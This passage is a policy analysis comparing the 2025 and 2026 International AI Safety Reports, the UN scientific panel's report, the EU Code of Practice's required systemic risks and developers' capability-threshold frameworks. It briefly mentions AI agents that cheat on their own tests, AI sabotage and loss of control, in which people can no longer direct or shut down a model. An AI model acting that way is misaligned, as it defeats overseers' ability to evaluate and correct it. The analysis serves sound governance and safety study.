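The 2025 edition ran into this problem. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. They included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments, though nobody yet knew what o3 could do outside the tests.

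The 2025 edition described two approaches that might ease the dilemma. In the first, a company or government decides in advance which safeguards it will introduce if a particular warning sign appears, so a danger that nobody detects triggers no safeguards. In the second, a government requires developers to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it. A lack of evidence then counts against release, which protects the public better but could also delay harmless models.

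The 2025 edition treated the dilemma as a problem for policymakers to manage. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also use it to help decide which risks to cover. They concentrate on the areas where they think it is worst, and call their subject "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. The phrase can mislead, because an emerging risk in this sense, such as voice-cloning fraud, may already have many victims.

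### Do the reasons explain the new list?

Bengio explains the narrower scope in the foreword to the 2026 edition. He writes that the change followed "extensive consultation", that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

The consultation is hard to assess, because the foreword does not say who took part or what they asked for.

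Uncertainty does not explain which risks the 2026 edition kept and which it dropped. In 2025, Bengio divided the main risks into well-established harms and those for which evidence was still emerging. The well-established harms were scams, sexual images made without consent or showing children, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The second group included large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. The 2026 edition keeps scams, sexual images and unreliability from the first group, but drops bias and privacy. It also drops copyright, although the 2025 edition had described the law on AI training data as uncertain.

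The link to frontier capabilities explains more of the narrower scope, but not all of it. Cloned voices become more convincing as models improve, and a more capable model can do more of an office worker's job, while privacy and copyright problems depend more on what data companies collect and how they use it. But a companion app does not need the most capable model to make a lonely person dependent on it, and human autonomy is the one risk the 2026 report added. Greater capability could also make bias worse. A model that once ranked applications for a recruiter to read can now act as an agent that rejects applicants and writes to them before anyone reviews the decision. The Bletchley Declaration does not fully explain the scope either, since the frontier risks it singled out (misuse, control and cybersecurity) include neither jobs nor autonomy.

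The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is a better explanation for leaving harms out, but its members were appointed only in February 2026 and it first met in March. Its remit also includes the economic effects of AI, so avoiding duplication would have been a reason to drop the report's coverage of jobs as well.

None of the three reasons alone explains the 2026 list. The International AI Safety Report probably kept the harms its writers expected to grow as AI improves, included two broad social effects they considered too important to omit, and relied on other bodies to cover the rest. This is a defensible editorial judgement, but it rests on priorities as well as science.

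Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, has a different emphasis in one of the report's forewords. He writes that safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South, and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. The 2025 edition covered that subject under the research divide. Vaishnaw does not criticise the narrower scope, and he describes the new edition as covering concentration of power, although that risk has no entry of its own.

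### Who writes and reviews the report

More than 30 people write the report, led by the chair, two lead writers and the leaders of each chapter. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the government-nominated panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The 2026 reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. The writers must consider the comments but need to accept only those they find appropriate. The chair is ultimately responsible for the report.

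Governments therefore have less control than the list of nominating countries might suggest. Their nominees seem to have had some early influence on scope, since Bengio thanked the panel in 2024 for comments that initially shaped it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as technical feedback only and say that the panel does not endorse any particular policy. This arrangement protects the writers from political pressure. It also makes it easier for governments to take part, since their nominees don't commit them to anything.

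The report names its reviewers but does not publish their comments, so readers cannot tell whether a civil society reviewer objected to the removal of the entry on bias. NIST published the comments on its drafts, so anyone can compare what the ACLU asked for with the final framework.

The report records disagreement about evidence. The interim version had a page near the end titled "Differing views". Neither full edition has a page with that title, so readers find disagreements in the discussion of each risk. For example, Bengio wrote in 2025 that some experts considered loss of control implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. Listing these views separately is more honest than averaging them, but a minister can't learn from the list how many experts hold each view or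 who they are.

The first two versions also stated that the contributors disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". The 2026 introduction says more mildly that contributors "differ on some points", then stresses their shared belief in open scientific discussion. The change may be only editorial, and it does not show that the experts have converged. The 2026 edition still reports sharp disagreement, for instance among economists about whether AI will substantially reduce employment and wages.

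### Which countries took part

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated panel members for the interim report. The same thirty countries did so for the 2025 edition, and the OECD joined them. For the second edition, the number of countries fell to 29, according to a notice on Bengio's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report's list of nominating countries no longer includes the United States, which Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce had represented on both earlier panels. The report does not explain the change.

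Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other American universities still helped write the 2026 edition, and the leading American AI companies reviewed it. But the report no longer had a nominee from the US government, which has the most direct authority over those companies. That could make it easier for officials in Washington to ignore the findings, although nominating a member never obliged them to act on the report. China nominated a member for all three versions.

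### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members for three years. They serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments. Each year they must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Like the Safety Report's writers, they inform policy without recommending specific policies. The founding resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

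The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, in time for an intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva. It covers benefits as well as harms, and has seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses of AI in research, medicine, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security, technical systems and the environment
- human rights, public information and democratic life
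- culture, personal wellbeing and autonomy, and the safety of children
- how people manage and govern AI, and how reliable it is

These headings mostly describe areas of life rather than causes of harm, so the man with the AI companion would come under personal wellbeing and autonomy whether or not a fraudster was involved. A government can easily find the ministry responsible for each area, but it can tell less from the headings about who caused the harm.

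The panel had only three months after its first meeting to write the report, and it says it concentrated on some of the most pressing issues. It touched on all six risks that the Safety Report had dropped, some only briefly. The main text of the panel's report is about 40 pages, roughly as long as the 2025 Safety Report's sections on those six risks alone.

| Risk dropped in 2026 | Space in the 2025 Safety Report | Treatment by the UN panel |
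|---|---|---|
| Bias | About 8 pages | A few sentences on discrimination, with much more on languages and cultures that AI serves badly |
| Environment | About 11 pages | One paragraph, an entry in the list of evidence gaps, and plans for a separate brief |
| Privacy | About 5 pages | Short passages on surveillance and on companion apps that collect intimate data |
| Copyright | About 5 pages | Passing mentions |
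| Market concentration | About 5 pages | A full section on the few companies that control chips, computing power and leading models |
| Research divide | About 4 pages | Two sections on unequal access and on countries' capacity to shape AI |

The panel gives the fullest treatment to the two subjects missing from the Safety Report's footnote. It reports, for example, that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The panel's membership may have influenced this emphasis. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries, while three of the 29 countries that nominated members to the Safety Report's panel are African.

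The panel says that discrimination by AI often affects people who are already marginalised, but its detailed case study of bias is about language. In Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". This is a serious harm to a group of people that an American hiring lawsuit would not reveal. However, neither the UN report nor the 2026 Safety Report contains much evidence about biased hiring or lending.

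The panel's first brief, in September, was about loss of control, which the Safety Report already covers, and did not fill these gaps. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects to that choice and to the panel's lack of openness.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the July report for defining AI systems as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio argues that this wording leaves out the people who design and train them, and does so more than the earlier OECD and EU definitions on which it draws. The panel does hold developers responsible in other passages. It says that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm from AI persuasion, which Salvaggio welcomes, and it complains that companies largely design their own safety tests.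 The objection therefore applies more to the definition than to the findings, though lawmakers may well copy the definition and ignore the rest. The Safety Report's "malfunctions" category has a similar weakness, because a chatbot that flatters people after its developer rewarded it for pleasing them is working much as its training would lead anyone to expect.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and is ultimately responsible for its contents. But on the UN panel he is one of two elected co-chairs, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel's report represents a "broad consensus" that members need not accept in every detail. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes statements from both co-chairs that suggest different priorities. Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause a catastrophe.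 Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

The two bodies share other people too. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advise the Safety Report and sit on the UN panel, and Hoda Heidari, another panel member, helped write the first two versions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also cites the 2026 Safety Report repeatedly and uses its term "evidence dilemma". A policymaker who finds the same conclusion in both documents should not count it as two independent findings. Copyright, which had about five pages in the 2025 Safety Report, now has no section in either report, although the overlap should in principle help the two bodies divide the work.

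## The EU Code of Practice and its required and optional risks

Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice while he was finishing the first full Safety Report. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees not to release a model until it has judged the model's systemic risks acceptable. In March 2025 the drafters cut the required risks to four and left out discrimination. Some negotiators of the AI Act, the law behind the Code, objected publicly.

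The safety chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a model currently counts if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both above that threshold. The drafters assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

### What EU law means by systemic risk

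Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
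- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the businesses that build on a model to the people who use their products.

Help with making a dangerous pathogen easily fits the definition of systemic risk. Only a very capable model could guide a novice through the work, the result could be a public health emergency, and one model can reach millions of users. A model that gives worse career advice to people who write in a regional dialect is harder to classify. It could harm many people's rights across many products, but weaker models may do the same, so the risk may not be "specific" to the most advanced ones.

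The Act's recitals explain its purpose but do not create duties of their own. Recital 110 gives a wide range of examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control, harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. A question-and-answer text published by IEU Monitoring (2024), apparently the Commission's own, also gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example.

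The recital's examples do not fit the article's first condition well, possibly because the two have different origins. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) write in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the recital comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary international text on advanced AI. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer. Companies following the Hiroshima text were meant to pay attention to a broad set of risks, but did not have to show that each risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities.

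### From six risks to four

The drafters published the first version of the Code on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The law firm DLA Piper (2024) lists six risks in the first draft, including large-scale discrimination. Companies would have had to base their risk assessments on that list, according to *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* by the law firm A&O Shearman.

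The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, asked the drafters to broaden the discrimination entry by dropping the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) instead requires every signatory to assess four "selected" risks and lists discrimination separately, under "other types of risks for potential consideration".

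| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Listed | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Listed | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Listed | For potential consideration | Example to draw on |
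| Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | Not among the six | For potential consideration | Example to draw on |
| Damage to the environment | Not among the six | For potential consideration | Example to draw on |
| Concentration of power | Not among the six | Not listed | Example to draw on |

Accounts differ on when discrimination left the compulsory list. Some date the change to the second draft, which listed fundamental rights in general among "additional risks for consideration". Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, two of whom took part in the working groups, say that discrimination stayed on the compulsory list until the third draft. The drafters' notes on the third draft support this account. In them, the drafters write that the list "has been sharpened" since the second draft and that other laws deal better with some of the risks they had previously considered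 for it. The second draft therefore seems to have kept discrimination on the compulsory list while moving most other rights to the additional risks.

Under the third draft, a company also had to assess any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Critics were therefore overstating a little when they called this lower tier "optional". Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues support the word by citing a passage that made "systemic risk tiers" optional for these other risks. But those tiers are the levels at which a company treats a risk as more serious or unacceptable, and a company could have had to assess a risk without setting tiers for it. The critics were right about the practical effect, though, because the company itself would decide whether discrimination met the test, and it would save work by deciding that it did not.

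### The drafters' reasons

The drafters gave two reasons in their notes for leaving some risks off the required list. They wanted the list to contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as Article 3(65) requires. They also thought that other rules better covered some of the excluded risks, even though they called those risks serious. They named the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies.

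The chairs restated the first reason in a statement published with the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core component of the definition. Training runs keep growing, and estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The chairs also worried that if the duties covered every harm such models might cause, rules written for a handful of companies would apply to many more. They asked the Commission to raise or replace the threshold and to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

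Opponents suspected a commercial motive. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe a workshop in March 2025 at which a participant spoke of reducing the requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to the responsible commissioner, quotes an explanation that the drafters published with the third draft. They wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using an approach that many companies had already adopted. Both accounts suggest that the drafters also cared about how many companies would sign, though neither shows that a particular company secured the change. Wanting companies to sign is reasonable when drafting a voluntary code, but it has no bearing on what Article 3(65) means.

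### Do the objections fit the Act?

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the draft makes companies apply the same test twice. A model is covered because it is unusually capable, and companies must then trace each risk to those capabilities. CDT would count any serious harm that such a model spreads because so many people use it. The joint letter makes a similar argument and cites a letter from the Act's lead negotiators, who wrote that risks may be significant "due to their reach".

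The wording of Article 3(65) does not support the view that reach alone makes a risk systemic. Reach is one way a risk can have a significant impact on the market, but the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. That condition would be redundant if reach were enough. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they wanted, but they wrote it after the Act had passed, and it cannot remove a condition from the text.

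The critics' better argument concerns the rules on which models count. The Commission can designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones, and may consider how many people and businesses use it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which by DeepSeek's account used too little computing power to pass the threshold. If the Commission designated R1 because so many Europeans used it, DeepSeek would have to assess the four required risks. But it could argue that harms caused by R1's popularity were not specific to high-impact capabilities, even though that popularity was the reason for the designation, and legislators are very unlikely to have intended this.

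Recital 110 also supports the critics' case, but less than they suggest. It makes it very hard to argue that discrimination can never be a systemic risk, but the drafters did not argue that. They presumed that four risks qualify and left companies to judge the rest. The recital does not justify treating its examples so differently, since it mentions discrimination in much the same way as disinformation and weapons. The Act does not require a separate list of presumed risks either, so the drafters could have included discrimination in theirs.

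CDT also tries to show that discrimination meets the drafters' test. It cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were also more prejudiced against people who used it. If that pattern holds elsewhere, some kinds of discrimination get worse as capabilities improve. The research concerns an American dialect, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in Europe. Still, the link to capability seems at least as direct as the one for manipulation, which the drafters kept. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a response from the company that runs the largest platform for sharing AI models, argues that there is no convincing evidence that the most advanced models play a major part in misinformation on online platforms.

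A few months earlier, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a response to the first draft, had described another route from capability to discrimination. Its example is a model that developers market as able to summarise a person's whole history and legal situation well enough to decide on unemployment benefits. No agency would give that decision to a weak model, so if the model then makes the same mistake about one group in every agency that uses it, the harm depends on an advanced capability as well as on reach. This argument fits Article 3(65) better than the argument from reach alone, because it meets the first condition instead of relying on a way around it.

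CDT's appeal to international consensus is less convincing. CDT points out that the 2025 Safety Report counted privacy and environmental damage as systemic risks, but the report did not use the term in the EU's sense. CDT also complains that the third draft omits the environment altogether, but it appears in the list of other risks. The 2026 Safety Report has since dropped its entries on bias, privacy and the environment, so the argument now has less support.

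### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters' second reason depends on whether the other laws really cover the excluded risks. CDT went through each of them and found gaps:

- **The rest of the AI Act.** Most of its duties on fundamental rights fall on the makers and users of AI systems, meaning finished products. A product that the Act does not class as high-risk may have few duties or none, even if it runs on a very powerful model. Only public bodies and some private ones must assess the impact on fundamental rights.
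- **The GDPR.** It can apply to AI models, but regulators decide case by case whether a particular model contains personal data.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess systemic risks applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies, which do not include every model developer, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

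The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so the maker of a screening tool must manage risks to applicants' rights. The maker of a general chatbot built on the same model would probably not have those duties, even if the chatbot advises people on what salary to ask for. If it regularly suggests lower salaries to women, there may be no company in the supply chain that was required to check for this. The drafters' argument is therefore reasonable for recruitment tools but much weaker for general assistants, which are the main product of the companies covered by the safety chapter.

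The recruitment firm can test the tool and change its instructions, but it cannot retrain the model. CDT notes that the Act requires the firm to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information. The third draft also did not require model developers to tell such firms how they had checked their training data for bias, so a firm could find that its tool rejects older applicants too often and have no way of learning why.

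The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and the third draft of the Code gave them 15 days to do so. CDT takes this duty as a sign that the Code was meant to cover fundamental rights. It adds that the Commission can reject technical standards that neglect those rights and write its own rules instead, and finds it "perplexing" that the same neglect should be acceptable in the Code. The duty to report does not determine what a company must assess, because the two duties are separate, but a company that never looks for a harm is less likely to notice an incident.

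### Child abuse material and intimate images

The third draft placed sexual images of children, and intimate images made without the subject's consent, in the same lower tier as discrimination. The joint letter objected to this and to the downgrading of fundamental rights. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, CDT's European office and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children online. The signatories wrote that the Code should not treat the protection of human rights and efforts to prevent child abuse material as "optional features".

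Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues would give this duty to model developers because a model trained on abuse images can produce more of them, and often only the developer can search the training data. Outside researchers found such images in LAION-5B, a well-known dataset, because its makers had opened it to inspection. Most developers keep their data private, so a company that builds an app on someone else's model cannot check it.

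This is a strong argument about who should act, but it does not make the risk "systemic" under Article 3(65). Programs that "undress" people in photographs do not need the most advanced models, so a company could fairly say that the harm, however serious, is not specific to frontier capabilities. Discrimination by a model that takes over a whole benefits system more plausibly meets the definition. The critics' objection about these images is therefore to the Act, which ties the duty to assess systemic risk to a narrow idea of capability. NIST had no such condition to meet and gave the images their own entry.

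### Pressure from other directions

Hugging Face also objected to the list, but wanted nearly the opposite change from CDT. In March 2025 it argued that only cyber offence was concrete enough for developers to measure. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current language models, and compared loss of control to science fiction. It wrote that large companies could produce tests that looked relevant, but small and open developers could not show they had been careful because scientists did not agree on how to test for these risks. At a minimum, it proposed moving the doubtful entries to the lower tier until the first review, expected after two years.

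Hugging Face has a commercial interest in light duties for open developers, and its comment about science fiction looks weaker now that researchers have studied AI agents that try to cheat on their own tests. Its proposal also fits the Act poorly. Recital 110 explicitly mentions weapons and problems of control, so making both optional would have been open to the same objection as making discrimination optional. Hugging Face had a stronger case when it complained that the first draft neglected accidents caused by hasty commercial deployment. The recital also mentions "major accidents" and "disruptions of critical sectors", but neither has ever been among the required risks.

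*Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), from the consumer group BEUC, accepts that the Act limits what the Code can contain, but says that the law left "ample margin" for stronger consumer protection and names the list of risks as one of the draft's two main shortcomings. That position is easier to defend than the claim that the Act required a longer list.

Some respondents wanted the Code to require less. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, describes parts of the draft as overly complex and as going beyond the Act.

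Support for the four risks came mainly from people who work on AI safety. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says companies must manage these risks by default, and calls the Code's lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies the best of their kind. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the safety chapter will push leading companies towards safer practices. But The Future Society, which also works on the risks of advanced AI, signed the joint letter with rights groups.

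### What the final Code requires

The final text keeps the four risks, now called "specified systemic risks", and requires every signatory to assess them. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk covers accidents as well as attacks. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

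The drafters changed the lower tier more than the upper one. They removed the heading about "potential consideration" and required every company to search for other risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories compile a list of possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that they "will draw upon", including discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Public mental health, economic security and concentration of power were added after the third draft.

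This change left the capability test in place. A company must examine each risk on its list against three "essential characteristics", which repeat the three conditions in Article 3(65). The drafters added a model's reach to a second group of "contributing" characteristics, so wide use can strengthen the case for counting a risk as systemic but cannot make up for a missing link to advanced capabilities. The same group includes the characteristic that a risk grows with capability. This weakens CDT's point about dialect, because a company could accept that larger models produce more prejudiced output and still conclude that the prejudice is not "specific" to them.

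Suppose a company is about to release an agent that can run an employer's entire recruitment process. It has to consider discrimination at the start, using published research, records of past incidents and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. If it decides that the risk is systemic, it must describe how the harm might occur, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and reassess, or keep the model off the market.

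These steps are nearly the same as those for the four specified risks. The main difference is that for those four, the company must define measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level the model has not reached. For discrimination, it may use other criteria if such levels would not suit, which is sensible because a model can become more biased without becoming more capable.

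If the company instead decides that discrimination is not systemic, the safety chapter requires no further work on it as a risk in its own right. "Discriminatory bias" remains on a list of tendencies that can contribute to other systemic risks. The company must also describe its risk assessment in a report to the AI Office before release, so it cannot keep a decision to drop a risk entirely private. Under the Code, signatories should resolve doubts about the list in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm would be. METR (2025), a sample safety framework from an organisation that tests AI models, describes a hypothetical company that covers the four risks and any others specific to its model's capabilities. This suggests that developers will read the test much as the drafters did.

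The rights groups therefore won a requirement that providers look for the harms the groups cared about, but the Code does not guarantee that anyone will assess those harms fully. Hugging Face's proposal to demote three of the four required risks failed.

### Who signed, and how enforcement stands

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online summary of the drafting. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta still has to show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks.

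The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until a year later. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. So in December 2026 the Commission can enforce the duties for new models, while many older ones still have time to comply.

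The Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code, which matters most for risks outside the four. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe a "presumption of compliance" for companies that follow the Code, but under the third draft's preamble, following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance, and gaps in the Code did not excuse a company from assessing systemic risks. The AI Office could still challenge a company that had considered discrimination and set it aside, and if the company resisted, the EU's courts would have to decide what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

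## Developers' safety frameworks and their capability thresholds

Leading AI companies were testing their models for most of the EU Code's four required risks before anyone drafted the Code. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for newer laws in California and New York. The dangers a company chooses to test for can therefore end up in a legal definition.

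### How a capability threshold works

Most companies build their frameworks around capability thresholds, which they set in much the same way. OpenAI's approach to biological weapons is typical.

1. The company chooses an outcome to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack with a biological weapon could be that bad.
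2. It describes how a model could help to cause that outcome. Many people who might want such a weapon lack the skills to make one, and a model could act as their expert adviser.
3. It sets a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat to a novice, meaning someone with only a basic technical background.
4. It tests the model. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do, because a determined user may get more out of it than a careless tester would.
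5. It attaches safeguards. A model at the High level needs protections against misuse before release, and security controls so that nobody steals it.

OpenAI also has a "Critical" level for models that could create an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology, a model would reach this level if it could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

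The third step depends on a comparison with what people could do without the model. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools people had in 2021. The fixed date lets it count the combined effect of small improvements. Together, these might let a novice do what only a specialist could do in 2021, even if no model looked significantly more helpful than the one before. However, OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

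### Why some harms fit badly

OpenAI sets thresholds only for what it calls tracked categories. An ability becomes one if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable route from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level of deaths or damage in OpenAI's definition.
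- Net new: the same people could not have caused the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI does not publish its answers for the harms it leaves out, but some of them are easy to guess.

| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Bias in hiring | Widespread job losses |
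|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Largely | Partly, since results depend on how employers use the model | Hardly at all |
| Severe | Yes | Probably not on this scale | Possibly |
| Net new | Yes, if novices gain an ability they lacked | No | Partly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | No, because a court can order compensation | Usually not |

Job losses could be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition if lost wages count as economic damage. American workers earn roughly $12 trillion a year, so a 2% fall in total wages would cost them about $240 billion a year. But the loss would probably build up over several years, through the decisions of thousands of employers using models from several companies. No one could predict it by testing a single model, and governments would have time to respond.

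OpenAI's "net new" criterion makes sense for weapons, since a company would waste effort guarding facts that anyone can find in a library. But it can exclude bias in hiring because that harm is already common. If a screening tool spread an old prejudice to ten times as many applicants, the harm might meet the criterion, because OpenAI counts a new scale as new, but it would then probably fail the severity criterion.

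The criteria also exclude some severe harms. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower tier of "research categories", for abilities that do not yet meet all five criteria. It promises to study these abilities further but sets no High or Critical threshold for them. A harm can therefore be left off the main list because it is hard to test for, even if it could kill many people.

OpenAI applies the criteria with some flexibility. It tracks AI that speeds up AI research, which does not injure anyone directly, because new dangers might then appear faster than the company could find and control them. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on an indirect route to severe harm. One could make a similar argument about the slow loss of trust in elections or courts, which OpenAI does not track.

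### What each company tracks

Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has begun to rewrite its 2025 framework, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The table's entries for Microsoft, xAI and Cohere describe their 2025 frameworks.

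| Company | Framework | Main risks | Rule for choosing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | The five criteria above |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | The risk could be catastrophic |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | The risk is severe and may arise from a frontier model's high-impact capabilities |
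| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which followed its 2025 Frontier AI Framework | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | In the 2025 text, outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | The risk threatens national security or public safety on a large scale |
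| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Malicious use or loss of control could cause a catastrophe |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malware, child sexual abuse material, discriminatory outputs, insecure code | The risk is known, measurable or observable today |

The first six companies largely agree, but they did not reach their lists independently. OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. Four of OpenAI's five criteria closely match Meta's, and OpenAI made the test stricter by adding a fifth, that the risk must be measurable. OpenAI also modelled some of its reporting on Anthropic's policy. The companies' agreement on which dangers to name is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had drawn up its list separately.

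The companies differ most over broad social effects. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks in general and is the only one of the six frameworks with a threshold for manipulation. In April 2026, the company added another type of threshold, the "tracked capability level", which it uses in some domains alongside its critical levels.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, considered research on catastrophic risks too immature to guide its work, so its 2025 framework concentrated on harms that its customers could already encounter. Cohere's is therefore the only one of these lists that includes discriminatory outputs. This approach also suits its business, since a bank that buys a chatbot worries more about a discrimination claim than about a pandemic. The larger companies' approach suits them too, because it requires them to do the most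 about dangers that rarely arise in ordinary sales.

### Whether a bad result can delay a release

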